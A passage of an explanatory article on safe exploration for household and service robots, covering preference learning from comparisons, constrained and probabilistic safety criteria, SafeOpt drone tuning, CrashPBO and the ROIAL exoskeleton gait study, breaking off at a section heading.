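# Safe exploration for household and service robots that learn from their users' preferences

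## How a robot learns from comparisons, and why its trials can do harm

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without its trials doing serious harm. Exploration means trying behaviors whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. A chess program loses some games when it explores, but a household robot moves a real arm or body near people and their belongings, so a badly chosen trial can break a dish or injure someone before the robot has learned anything useful.

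Household and service robots need to learn partly because their owners want different things. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one person who wants an object as quickly as possible and another who prefers cautious movements. Few people could write such a preference as a formula, but most can watch a robot do something in two ways and say which they prefer.

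A robot arm carries a mug of hot coffee from the kitchen counter to the table, past a person in a chair. The owner watches two runs that differ in speed, distance from the person and height above the table, and picks the one she prefers. Her choice is a preference comparison. Researchers have studied similar tasks. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), people trained a simulated arm that carries coffee near a person and a laptop. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), participants taught a physical seven-joint arm to carry a cup close to a table.

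### The learning loop

The robot performs or displays two behaviors, and the owner says which she prefers. The robot uses her answer to revise its estimate of her utility, a number that measures how much she likes a behavior. It then chooses the next pair and repeats the process.

Utility has to depend on things the robot can measure. Merker and colleagues use a weighted sum. They total each quantity, such as the mug's distance from the person, along the whole run, multiply each total by a weight, and add the results. For the arm in the kitchen, learning the owner's taste would mean estimating three weights, for speed, distance and height.

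The link between utility and answers is the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)/c))

Here uA and uB are the utilities of the two runs, and c is the noise in the answers. Suppose a slow, distant run has a utility of 0.8 for the owner, a fast, close run has 0.3, and c is 0.25. The difference of 0.5 divided by 0.25 is 2, and 1/(1 + exp(−2)) is about 0.88, so she picks the slow run about 88% of the time. She picks the fast one the rest of the time, perhaps because she looked away. If c were 1, she would pick the slow run only about 62% of the time, and a single answer would reveal little.

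The robot learns by using the formula in reverse, to infer the owner's preferences from their answers. Suppose it starts by assuming that the owner is equally likely to be cautious, in which case the slow run is better by 0.5, or hurried, in which case it is worse by 0.5. After one answer in favor of the slow run, the probability that the owner is cautious rises from 50% to 88%. A second such answer raises it to 98%, while a second answer against the slow run brings it back to 50%. Real systems do the same calculation over many possible sets of weights. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a neural network to estimate the utility, adjusting it until the Bradley–Terry formula gives high probability to the user's answers.

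For subjective judgments, comparisons are much more reliable than ratings, according to *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019). But each comparison yields only one bit of information (*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, 2020), so the choice of pairs matters a great deal. A common method picks the pair with the largest expected information gain, which is how much the robot expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the weights. A good pair is one where the robot cannot predict the answer but the owner can give it easily. Two nearly identical runs make a poor pair because she would answer almost at random. Two runs that differ only in height are also a poor pair if the robot already has a firm estimate of how much height matters to her.

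Merker and colleagues refined this method. Their robot first learns from demonstrations, then detects which features the teacher neglected and discards what it had inferred about those features, so that its questions focus on them. In simulation, their version scored 13% higher than the standard method after five questions, averaged over 20 set-ups. In a study with 12 people, who answered ten questions per task, the refinement improved what the robot learned, and so did telling people which feature to watch.

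Information gain has no term for harm, so a fast pass with the mug a few centimeters from someone's sleeve counts as a good question whenever the robot cannot predict how the owner would judge it. Dennler and colleagues show that as the robot's estimate approaches the user's true preferences, the most informative queries consist of behaviors with utility near zero, so the user sees little progress. Their algorithm draws candidates from around the behaviors that the user has ranked highly, then spreads them out enough for the user to tell them apart. People used it to teach a physical robot arm to hand over objects. This improves the behaviors that users see, but the algorithm still relies only on preferences, and an owner in a hurry may well prefer the fast pass.

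### Trials that nobody can undo

Leaving out every worrying run limits what a robot can learn. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* that a robot learning purely from experience, without a model of what its actions cause, cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. Estimates of utility also become less accurate. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models, which are programs that score robot behavior from video, with human judgments of real robot runs. When the task was to pick up and place objects, the models ordered pairs of runs as people did 72 to 77% of the time. For tool use, they did so only 52 to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot knocks a lid into a bowl it was instructed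 to avoid, and all three models still give high scores. Tian and colleagues attribute the errors to training data with too few failures, which are hard to collect because physical trials take time and dangerous ones put hardware at risk.

Merker and colleagues faced the same difficulty in designing their user study. They showed participants simulated runs because a physical arm executing arbitrary movements is unsafe without a shield, a separate mechanism that checks each command and replaces unsafe ones. But with a shield, participants would have seen only acceptable behavior, and an estimate based only on acceptable behavior tends to overvalue runs that people would reject.

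Simulation is therefore a sensible place to ask many of the questions. Liu and colleagues have the robot learn a model of how its actions change its surroundings, then show the user planned behaviors that it never executes. The model needs data, which their method gathers through random actions or by rewarding visits to unfamiliar states. On a physical arm, collecting that data would again require exploration. An animation also gives the owner no direct sense of how it feels to sit beside the arm.

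Eventually the robot moves the mug in a real room, where a spill may burn someone and the programmer can't undo it by restarting the run, as in simulation. Tea and coffee are often served at 71 to 85 °C, according to *Impact of Very Hot Drink Consumption Habits, Age, and Sex*. In *Modeling Skin Injury from Hot Spills on Clothing*, Log (2017) calculated a skin damage index for a small amount of hot water soaking the cloth over a thigh, with 1.0 marking a partial-thickness burn. The index was 0.23 at 80 °C, 0.97 at 85 °C and 4.27 at 90 °C, so a few degrees separate almost no injury from a serious one. Most of the damage developed within the first few seconds. Removing the wet cloth after 2.5 seconds halved the index, but correcting the robot's estimates later would not have changed it.

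Physical trials are also few, because an owner will not sit through thousands of bad runs while the robot's average performance improves. Merker and colleagues' simulated experiments drew on 50,000 prepared trajectories for each scene, while each participant answered ten questions per task. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a single user's feedback as often sparse and noisy, and warn that learning with the user present may expose people or hardware to unsafe behavior during early exploration.

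The owner chose to train the robot, but the person in the chair it passes may be a guest or a child who did not agree to take part. If only the owner answers the robot's questions, the other person's fear or discomfort affects the estimate only as far as the owner considers it. That person may also be easier to hurt. Water at 60 °C can cause a second-degree burn in an adult after 3 seconds, and children suffer serious burns from shorter exposures, according to *Water Temperature From Hot Water Outlets in a Major Public Hospital*.

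Researchers studied these difficulties well before anyone sold humanoids for the home. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observed that standard exploration methods assume ergodicity, meaning that any state can eventually be reached from any other, so every mistake is reversible. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which can't recover from a crash. Unlike those methods, a novice pilot of a model helicopter lifts off only briefly and stays low enough to land safely if the engine stops. Moldovan and Abbeel cited an earlier method by Hans and colleagues (2008), but objected that it relied on a best estimate of the robot's surroundings and ignored how uncertain that estimate was, so it could not prove safety.

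Moldovan and Abbeel proposed allowing only policies that leave the robot able to return to a home state with at least a chosen probability. A policy is the rule by which a robot chooses its next action from what it senses. For the kitchen arm, the home state might be the mug standing upright on the counter, and the arm should still be able to put it back there whenever the owner calls a halt. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently, so Moldovan and Abbeel substituted a stricter condition that a computer can handle, which makes the robot explore less than it safely could. Four years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) included safe exploration in a short list of research problems for the wider field, with a cleaning robot as the example. The robot should experiment with mopping strategies but never put a wet mop in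 an electrical outlet.

### What "safe" can mean

A manufacturer who calls the kitchen arm safe could mean that it causes little harm on average, that it will probably not spill on anyone during a run, or that it cannot do so under stated conditions. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) groups research on robot control along similar lines, from methods that only encourage a robot to meet constraints to methods that guarantee it will.

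The usual mathematical form of the claim about averages is the constrained Markov decision process. It describes a robot that moves from state to state. In each state it chooses an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. Every step brings a reward, for doing the task well, and a cost, for doing something undesirable. The robot should find the policy that solves

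maximize E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

where r and c are the reward and cost at each step, E is the average over many runs, and d is the cost budget. The second half is an expected-cost constraint. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the most popular formulations, largely because cost and reward have the same structure. An algorithm can subtract the cost, times some multiplier, from the reward, and raise the multiplier whenever the average exceeds the budget.

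The budget limits the average cost, so a single run can exceed it. Suppose the cost is the number of tenths of a second that the mug spends within 30 cm of the seated person, and the budget d is 25. In 90 runs out of 100, the arm never comes that close. In the other ten, it holds the mug there for ten seconds, at a cost of 100 each. The average is 10, well within the budget, but any of those ten runs could scald the person. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give this arithmetic in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* and add that the multiplier offers no protection here, because it responds only to the average. Two policies with the same average cost receive the same correction, even if one concentrates its harm in a few runs.

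They also measured how uneven the harm is in practice by testing policies from five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25. The worst tenth of the runs had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies exceeded the budget even on average, so they are stronger evidence that the algorithms miss their aim of keeping average cost within budget than that the aim itself is weak. The exception is constrained policy optimization, whose average cost of 19 met the budget while its worst tenth averaged 139. It also did the task badly, scoring 2.9 while three of the other algorithms scored about 25. When Tetteh and Fleming tightened the constraints on navigation among dense hazards, scores fell sharply before the worst runs came within budget. On two simulated running tasks, several methods controlled the worst runs and kept their scores.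 They attribute this difference to a learner's need for frequent runs that are both safe and successful. The arm would have many such runs in a kitchen with a wide path behind the chair, but few in a narrow galley.

An expected-cost constraint can still be strict if the designer chooses the cost well. If a scald has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, a budget of 0.01 allows an average of at most one scald per hundred runs. For an arm that carries three drinks a day, that is about eleven scalds a year. The constraint can also cover the learning period. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every policy the learner runs must, with high probability, stay within the budget. This limits each policy's expected cost, so a single run may still exceed the budget.

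A claim about probability covers a single run, and requires the chance that anything goes wrong between counter and table to stay below, for example, one in a thousand. Brunke and colleagues define this level of safety for each moment separately. If the arm makes 200 control decisions per run and each has a 0.1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in the run can reach 20%. Wachi and colleagues call a bound on the whole run a joint chance constraint and report that it is hard to solve directly. Researchers often bound the expected number of violations instead, which is always at least as large as the probability of having one. A joint chance constraint is also hard to check by experiment. To support a figure of one in a thousand with 95% confidence, the arm would need about 3,000 runs without a violation. At three drinks a day that takes almost three years, and strictly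 speaking the count starts again each time an answer from the owner changes the policy.

The strongest claim is a hard limit, a condition that must hold at every moment, even if keeping it means less reward or goes against the user's preferences. For the arm, it might be that the mug never moves while it is within 30 cm of the person. Brunke and colleagues stress that a guarantee of this kind can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement. Suppose the camera misjudges distances by at most 3 cm and the person moves no faster than 1 meter per second. Suppose also that the arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop, during which it travels at most 5 cm and the person at most 20 cm. Then we can prove that the arm will keep the limit if it starts to brake when the camera shows 58 cm. If the person lunges for a ringing phone at 2 meters per second, the proof no longer applies because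 the assumption about their speed is false, and the mug can still be moving when it is 10 cm from them.

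## A quadrotor that tunes itself using only settings it can show to be safe

The braking proof for the kitchen arm works because an engineer supplied every number in advance, from the camera's error to the stopping time. When a robot tunes its own controller, nobody has those numbers yet. The robot has to try a new setting to learn how it behaves, and it needs some reason beforehand to expect the trial to be safe.

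In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) proposed SafeOpt, an algorithm for this problem. It searches for the highest-scoring setting under the condition that every setting it tries scores above a fixed threshold. One test case was therapy for spinal cord injuries, where a badly chosen pattern of electrical stimulation can be painful. On recorded data from injured rats, a standard search method soon chose patterns below the threshold, while SafeOpt safely explored a large share of the patterns it could reach.

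### A forecast for every untried setting

SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process to predict the score of each untried setting and estimate how wrong that prediction could be. The Gaussian process treats each unknown score as a random quantity with a bell-shaped distribution, and the scores of similar settings as correlated. A measurement at one setting therefore shifts the predictions for similar settings and reduces their uncertainty, but barely affects the predictions for very different ones. An engineer chooses beforehand how quickly the correlation fades as settings become less similar.

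In a simple example, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) has one gain to tune. The gain sets how strongly the drone corrects position errors, and it runs from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.5. Each test flight yields a score, and a score below 0 counts as unsafe. Before any flight, the model predicts a score of 0 for every gain, with a standard deviation of 10. The range within two standard deviations is −20 to 20, so the model alone can't be used to show that any gain is safe, and the engineer has to supply a safe starting point. She knows that gain 1 is stable, so she flies it and records a score of 12.

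Suppose the correlation between two gains is ρ = exp(−d²/2), where d is the difference between them, and ignore measurement error. After one score y, the forecast for another gain is

mean = ρ·y, standard deviation = 10·√(1 − ρ²)

For gain 1.5, ρ is 0.88, which gives a mean of 10.6, a standard deviation of 4.7 and a band from 1.2 to 20.0. With more scores, the same calculation uses matrices. These are the bands after each of three flights:

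| Gain | After gain 1 scores 12 | After gain 1.5 scores 15 | After gain 2 scores 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 to 20.0 | measured | measured |
| 2 | −8.6 to 23.2 | 8.3 to 20.1 | measured |
| 2.5 | −15.0 to 22.8 | −2.9 to 23.4 | −5.0 to 3.6 |

SafeOpt adds a gain to the safe set only if the lower end of its band clears the threshold. After the first flight, 1.5 qualifies and 2 does not. An ordinary optimizer that picks the gain with the highest upper end would fly 2 next, even though its score could be as low as −8.6. SafeOpt flies 1.5 instead, and it scores 15, which is high enough to add 2 to the safe set. Gain 2 then scores only 9, and the band for 2.5 still extends below zero, so the search ends with 1.5 as the best gain.

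With more settings, several usually pass at once. SafeOpt then tries the one with the widest band from two groups, maximizers and expanders. Maximizers are settings that might be the best, because the optimistic end of their band is at least as high as the highest pessimistic end in the safe set. Expanders are settings where a good result would admit at least one more setting. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tries the admitted setting with the highest optimistic end. In simulation, the simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it skipped low-scoring settings at the edge of the safe set that could have helped expand it.

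### Thirty flights and a crash

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause first tested SafeOpt on a real robot in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015). Their drone, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, had to move one meter sideways and settle within a five-second test. They tuned two gains, one for the position error and one for the speed, and allowed 10,000 combinations, including some certain to crash the drone. The starting combination was stable but performed poorly, and the safety threshold ruled out any that performed much worse.

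The original SafeOpt also needs an upper bound on how steeply the score can change from one setting to the next. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped this requirement and relied on the Gaussian process bands alone, as in the example above. Over 30 flights, the drone never used a combination that scored below the threshold. The first few flights tested settings close to the initial ones, later flights tested settings across the safe set, and the last ones fine-tuned settings within the best region. The drone ended up with a fast, smooth response.

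Berkenkamp and colleagues also worked out that ordinary Bayesian optimization, which does the same kind of search without the safe set, would have started at the corner of the range where the model was least certain. The gains there make the drone unstable. They don't report testing this on the drone, so the failure is a prediction.

The same three researchers did record a crash in a follow-up, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016). They tuned a more sophisticated controller and scored it by how closely the drone followed its target position. When they used that score as the only safety condition, the search accepted very aggressive settings. In theory these track the target well, but they amplify small measurement errors, and the researchers stopped the experiment after a serious crash. They then added a second safety condition, which limited the drone's rotation to 0.5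 radians per second and was modeled with its own Gaussian process. With both conditions in place, the search stopped expanding before it reached the dangerous settings.

The algorithm worked as designed in both experiments, but in the one that ended in a crash, the researchers had set it to keep the wrong quantity above the threshold.

### What the guarantee assumes

Sui and colleagues proved that, with a probability chosen in advance, every setting SafeOpt tries has a true score above the threshold. With the same probability, after a finite number of trials it finds a setting close to the best one it can safely reach. In the terms used for the kitchen arm, this is a claim about probability, but it covers the whole learning period instead of a single run. A setting's true score is its score once the noise averages out, so a particular run can still go badly even if the setting meets the condition.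 SafeOpt picks a setting before the run and does nothing during it, so it can't stop the mug halfway to the table.

The proof holds only if the bands are wide. In the original formula, the number of standard deviations on each side grows with the number of trials and the complexity of the score function. For 30 trials and a 5% chance of failure, it is at least 280 if the complexity term is 1 or more. With bands that wide, the drone in the example would never leave gain 1. Later derivations give tighter bands, but *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), a review covering 110 hardware studies, still describes them as often conservative. It reports that most practical applications of safe Bayesian optimization fix the width at two or three standard deviations. This often voids the guarantee, although the robot may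 still behave cautiously.

Berkenkamp and colleagues used a band of two standard deviations on either side of the predicted score. If the model is right, a score falls below the lower end of this band about 2.3% of the time. If all 30 flights had used settings whose lower end lay exactly on the safety threshold, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe flight would have been about 50%. Most of the settings were probably further inside the safe set, so the actual risk was lower, but 30 safe flights are not strong evidence that the risk was small.

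The other assumptions are easier to satisfy in a laboratory with overhead cameras than in a kitchen.

**Smoothness** requires similar settings to have similar scores. This is often reasonable for the arm's speed but may not be for the height of its path, since lowering the path by a centimeter can take the mug from just clearing the back of a chair to hitting it. A model based on gradual change would accept the lower path as safe because the higher one was. Stenger and colleagues cite work by Wischnewski and colleagues (2019) in which badly chosen model settings of this kind led to safety violations.

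The proof assumes that measurement errors average to zero and stay within known bounds. A person who usually sits still but occasionally reaches across the table produces many similar measurements and a few extreme ones. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) simulated noise that had frequent extremes and varied with the setting. A standard version of SafeOpt tried an unsafe setting, while their version, which draws many samples from the noise distribution to set the width of the bands, did not. However, their method needs a distribution to draw from, and nobody has a reliable one for the noise a family creates when eating breakfast together.

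The algorithm needs to start from a safe setting, and a household robot's manufacturer could supply a very slow one that it has tested thoroughly. That setting still has to be safe in the robot's current situation. The follow-up drone study handled changing conditions, such as a faster flight path, by requiring at least one setting already known to be safe for each condition. Without one, the algorithm would have to stop and ask an expert. In a home, a toddler sitting on the kitchen floor for the first time is a new condition, and the owner is unlikely to be an expert in robot control.

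After each run, the robot has to measure the quantity that it must keep above the safety threshold. It can measure distance, speed and contact force, but it can't tell how afraid a guest was as the mug went by unless someone asks. The crash in the follow-up study also shows that a measurement that looks sensible can easily miss the danger, even when it is chosen by engineers who know the machine well.

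*Event-triggered safe Bayesian optimization on quadcopters* (2024) points out that safe Bayesian optimization assumes the function it is learning does not change, although real conditions often do. If the owner moves the table or buys a heavier mug, old measurements may support settings that are no longer safe. Researchers have responded by building expected changes into the model or by discarding old data when the robot detects a change. In a home, however, a bad run may be the first sign that something has changed.

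These assumptions are more plausible for properties of the robot alone, such as how much its arm shakes at a given gain, than for anything that depends on where people are and what they do next.

### Stuck in one safe region

In the example of the drone with one gain, if gain 4 scored 20 but gains 2.5 and 3 scored below zero, SafeOpt would never find gain 4. It can expand the safe set only from settings already in it, and the measurements at 1, 1.5 and 2 carry almost no information about gain 4. This is why Sui and colleagues promise only the best setting that the algorithm can safely reach, which may be far worse than the best one overall.

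The kitchen arm could face the same gap. It may be safe to carry the mug either well in front of the seated person or behind the chair, but a search that changes the path a little at a time would have to try paths over the person's head to get from one to the other.

Cautious model settings can cause the same problem even without a gap. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026) ran SafeOpt on simulated problems that exactly matched the model's assumptions. SafeOpt caused few crashes, but it found settings no better than those from random search. On other test functions, which matched the assumptions only roughly, it sometimes stalled in its starting region and still crashed occasionally.

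*GoSafe* (2021) takes account of the robot's state during a run as well as the settings, and under suitable assumptions it can explore safe regions that are not connected to the starting one. Its developers tested it on hardware. A manufacturer could also supply a tested starting point in each region, for example one path in front of the chair and one behind it. An optimistic rule, like the one researchers used with exoskeleton wearers, also leaves more settings available to try, but some of them will turn out to be bad. Recent methods still need a good start. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), for example, assumes a safe initial set.

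If a household robot gets stuck with safe but inferior settings, its deliveries are slower or clumsier than they could have been, but nobody gets hurt. That is usually better than risking an unsafe setting, though the owner may lose patience and turn off the restriction to safe settings.

### Robot arms and comparisons

Tokmak and colleagues also tested their version on a simulated Franka Emika robot arm. They tuned two controller parameters over 200 trials, starting from one safe combination. Performance improved and no trial violated the safety condition, even though the best settings were close to the safety limit. The condition required the arm to get sufficiently closer to its target, which ruled out bad controllers but didn't account for people nearby. The guarantee also allowed up to a 10% chance of failure, which may be acceptable in simulation but is clearly too high for a real arm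 carrying hot coffee.

The number of parameters also limits the method, which the follow-up drone study describes as mostly suitable for problems with few of them. With more parameters, the calculations need a lot of computing power and a sensible model becomes hard to specify. The method therefore suits a controller with two gains better than a neural network policy with millions of weights, which developers usually train in simulation first.

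An owner's comparisons between settings could replace numerical scores. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) proved in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* that, for common models, the number of comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal setting grows at the same rate as the number of numerical scores needed. Their result uses the Bradley–Terry model of preferences and doesn't account for a safety limit.

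Adding a limit is hard because comparisons can show that one run is better than another, but not that either is good enough. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two utilities, so the owner's answers would stay the same if every utility rose by 10. The threshold that a pessimistic safe set needs therefore has to come from a physical measurement or from an absolute judgment such as "that was unsafe".

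Menn and colleagues let users make such a judgment. In their method, CrashPBO, a user compares two runs and can report either as a crash, which may mean a real crash or just a run they strongly disliked. The algorithm then adds artificial comparisons in which every successful run beats the crashed one. This lowers the estimated utility of similar settings, so the robot is less likely to try them.

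In simulated tests where about half of all settings counted as crashes, CrashPBO reduced the share of trials that crashed from 30% to 11% when users compared each new run with the best one so far. The final settings were also slightly better. Menn and colleagues then had three lab members tune a small drone's backflip, with 15 trials each. One ended up with a small flip, one with a round flip and one with a fast flip, and each person had two or three crashes. On a motorized pendulum, 4 of 20 attempts to swing it upright failed with CrashPBO, compared with 8 of 20 with the same method without crash reports.

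CrashPBO offers no safety guarantee, and it learns which settings are bad partly by trying them. That is reasonable for a palm-sized drone that takes about a minute to reset. Menn and colleagues define a crash as unwanted behavior that leaves the system recoverable. In a kitchen, that definition would include dropping a spoon but not scalding a child.

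## Choosing a walking gait from inside an exoskeleton

A person walking in a powered exoskeleton judges each trial while wearing the machine, and is also the person the machine is most likely to hurt. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology have studied this situation with Atalante, an exoskeleton that the company Wandercraft developed so that people with paralyzed legs can walk without crutches. Atalante has six motorized joints on each leg.

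The learning algorithm can only choose Atalante's gaits from a precomputed library. For each combination of settings, such as step length and step duration, an optimization program works out how every joint should move so that the steps repeat stably in a model of the wearer and the machine. The algorithm can still choose a gait that the wearer dislikes, but the engineers have left out gaits that make the model fall over.

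### Searching for a favorite

The first of these algorithms was CoSpar, from *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*. After each walk, the wearer says whether it was better or worse than the one before, and may suggest a change, such as a longer step. CoSpar records the suggestion as a preference for the suggested gait over the one just tried, even though the wearer hasn't walked with the suggested gait yet. To choose the next gait, it randomly draws a utility function that plausibly fits the feedback so far and tries the gait that function ranks highest. The draws differ widely at first, so the wearer tries varied gaits, but they increasingly agree on the favorites.

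Three able-bodied people each took 20 walks, with 15 step lengths to choose from between 8 and 18 cm. Each then walked with the step lengths that CoSpar rated best, average and worst for them, without knowing which was which. All three ranked the step lengths as CoSpar had predicted.

CoSpar updates its estimate for every gait in the library after each answer, which takes too long with five or more settings. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced LineCoSpar, which considers only the gaits along a random line through the current favorite and those the wearer has already tried. Six able-bodied people, all new to exoskeletons, used it to tune six settings over 30 walks, which they started and stopped themselves. Each then compared the predicted favorite with four random gaits. Four people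 preferred the favorite every time, one preferred it three times, and one preferred it once.

Neither algorithm has a rule for avoiding bad gaits. Both try fewer of them as they narrow the search to good ones, but if a gait frightens the wearer, the algorithm records only that the wearer preferred another gait.

### Why comparisons can't mark where "unsafe" begins

Suppose a wearer's utilities for gaits A, B and C are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and she never wants to repeat a gait with a utility below 0.5, which here means only C. If the noise in her comparisons is 0.2, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that she will prefer A to B about 82% of the time.

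A second wearer's utilities are all 0.4 higher than the first's, at 1.3, 1.0 and 0.6, so he would accept all three gaits. A third wearer's are 0.5 lower than the first's, at 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3, so he would refuse all three. All three wearers still prefer A to B 82% of the time, because the formula uses only the difference between the two utilities, which is 0.3 for each wearer.

The same holds for every other pair, so no number of comparisons can distinguish these wearers. The algorithm's estimates do have an absolute level, but it comes from the engineer's initial assumption that utilities are centered on zero, so it contains no information about what the wearer can tolerate.

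Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, therefore asked for a second kind of answer. After each walk, the wearer also gives an ordinal label, which is an absolute rating from an ordered list. Their list had four:

- **Very bad:** the wearer feels unsafe, or so uncomfortable that they never want to repeat the gait.
- **Bad:** the wearer dislikes the gait but doesn't feel unsafe or uncomfortable.
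- **Neutral:** the wearer would be willing to try it again.
- **Good:** the wearer would be willing to walk with it for a long time.

The "very bad" gaits make up what Li and colleagues call the region of avoidance, and the others form the region of interest. The probability that a wearer labels a gait "very bad" is

P(very bad) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b − u)/c))

where u is the gait's utility, b is the threshold between "very bad" and "bad", and c is the noise in the labels. Here u is compared with a fixed number instead of another utility, so adding a constant changes the prediction. With b at 0.5 and c at 0.3, the first wearer would label gait C "very bad" 73% of the time and the second wearer 42%. If the algorithm initially considers these two wearers equally likely, one "very bad" label for C raises the probability of the first to 64%, and three such labels raise it to 84%.

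Li and colleagues set the thresholds in advance, so the labels move the estimated utilities up or down relative to these thresholds. A label from a list of four can also carry up to two bits of information, while a choice between two gaits can carry only one. Comparisons are still useful for ranking gaits that have the same label.

### An optimistic rule for admitting gaits

ROIAL aims to map how much a wearer likes gaits across the whole region of interest, whereas CoSpar and LineCoSpar look for a single favorite. In each round it draws 500 gaits at random from the library and uses a Gaussian process to estimate their utilities. It keeps those that satisfy

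mean + λ × standard deviation > threshold

and has the wearer try the one with the largest expected information gain. The engineer chooses λ. If it is positive, uncertainty counts in a gait's favor, and if it is negative, uncertainty counts against it.

For example, a gait with an estimated utility of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3 scores 0.735 when λ is 0.45. That is above the threshold of 0.5, so ROIAL includes the gait. If λ is −0.45, the score falls to 0.465 and ROIAL excludes it. The table adds three more gaits and a column for λ = −2, which corresponds to the band of two standard deviations in the drone experiments with SafeOpt.

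| Mean and standard deviation | λ = −2 | λ = −0.45 | λ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.05 | 0.60, admit | 0.68, admit | 0.72, admit |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.00, refuse | 0.465, refuse | 0.735, admit |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | −0.20, refuse | 0.265, refuse | 0.535, admit |
| 0.4 and 0.05 | 0.30, refuse | 0.38, refuse | 0.42, refuse |

The optimistic rule admits the third gait even though the model gives it a 63% chance of being "very bad". It excludes the fourth, which has the same mean, because that estimate is less uncertain. Setting λ = 0.45 admits any gait with at least a 33% chance of being acceptable. A λ of −0.45 requires 67%, and −2 requires 98%, so even ROIAL's cautious setting is much more permissive than the rule for the drone.

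Li and colleagues deliberately accept an occasional bad trial, which they consider tolerable in this setting. They argue that earlier work on safe exploration is too conservative here because it treats every unsafe action as a catastrophe. A strictly pessimistic rule would also need a gait already known to be safe, whereas ROIAL picks its first gait at random. If the algorithm stayed near that first gait, its map of the wearer's preferences would have large gaps.

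Their argument is reasonable for Atalante because the library contains only gaits that are stable in the model, and a wearer who dislikes one can usually stop and say so. It would not be reasonable for the arm carrying coffee past a seated person, because the same rule could allow a path that is more likely to be unacceptable than not according to the model, and the person may have no way to stop the arm.

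### Forty walks with Atalante

Three non-disabled people tested ROIAL on the exoskeleton. The four settings were step length, step duration, and the maximum tilt of the pelvis sideways (roll) and forward or backward (pitch). These had 10, 7, 5 and 5 possible values, which gave a library of 1,750 gaits. Each person took 30 training walks, which covered less than 2% of the library, and then ten validation walks without knowing that the training had ended. They labeled every gait and could also compare it with the previous one.

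For validation, the researchers chose at least two gaits that the model predicted would be "bad", two "neutral" and two "good", and picked the other four at random. Most predictions were within one category of the wearer's label. With only four labels, this is a weak test, since a model that always predicted "neutral" would be within one category of every label except "very bad". The test is weakest at the boundary that matters for safety, because predicting "bad" for a gait the wearer found "very bad" also counts as within one category.

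To spare the wearers, the researchers left out gaits that the model predicted would be "very bad". As a result, nobody checked whether the gaits ROIAL had learned to avoid were really bad.

All three wearers strongly disliked gaits with the least pelvis roll and pitch, and they disagreed about step length and duration. Li and colleagues also estimated how much each setting influenced the predicted utilities, by scrambling its values and measuring the effect:

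| Wearer | Step length | Step duration | Pelvis roll | Pelvis pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, most experienced | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 2, experienced | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 3, first time | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

Pelvis pitch mattered most to the newcomer, while roll and step duration mattered most to the other two. With only three people, we can't tell whether this difference reflects experience or individual taste. If it reflects experience, a region of avoidance learned in the first week may be wrong a few months later.

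The choice of λ makes the experiment harder to interpret. In simulation, Li and colleagues found that lower values led to fewer trials in the region of avoidance. At −0.45, ROIAL predicted comparisons about as well as it did without any restriction, and predicted labels in the region of interest slightly better, so caution had almost no downside. But on the exoskeleton they used +0.45, and they don't explain the change. Two later doctoral theses, *Enabling Robust and User-Customized Bipedal Locomotion on Lower-Body Assistive Devices* (Tucker, 2023) and *User-aligned and Robust Bipedal Locomotion* (Li, 2026), give the same positive value, but they largely repeat the paper's wording and so don't confirm it independently. Still, the paper also describes its rule as optimistic, so a misprint seems unlikely.

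The wearers therefore probably met more bad gaits than the cautious simulations suggest. With a higher λ, ROIAL also needs more trials before it starts to avoid a bad region, and the wearers had only 30 training walks, while the simulations ran for up to 240. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the training gaits were "very bad", the number that would best show how well the method protected the wearers.

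### How noisy the labels are

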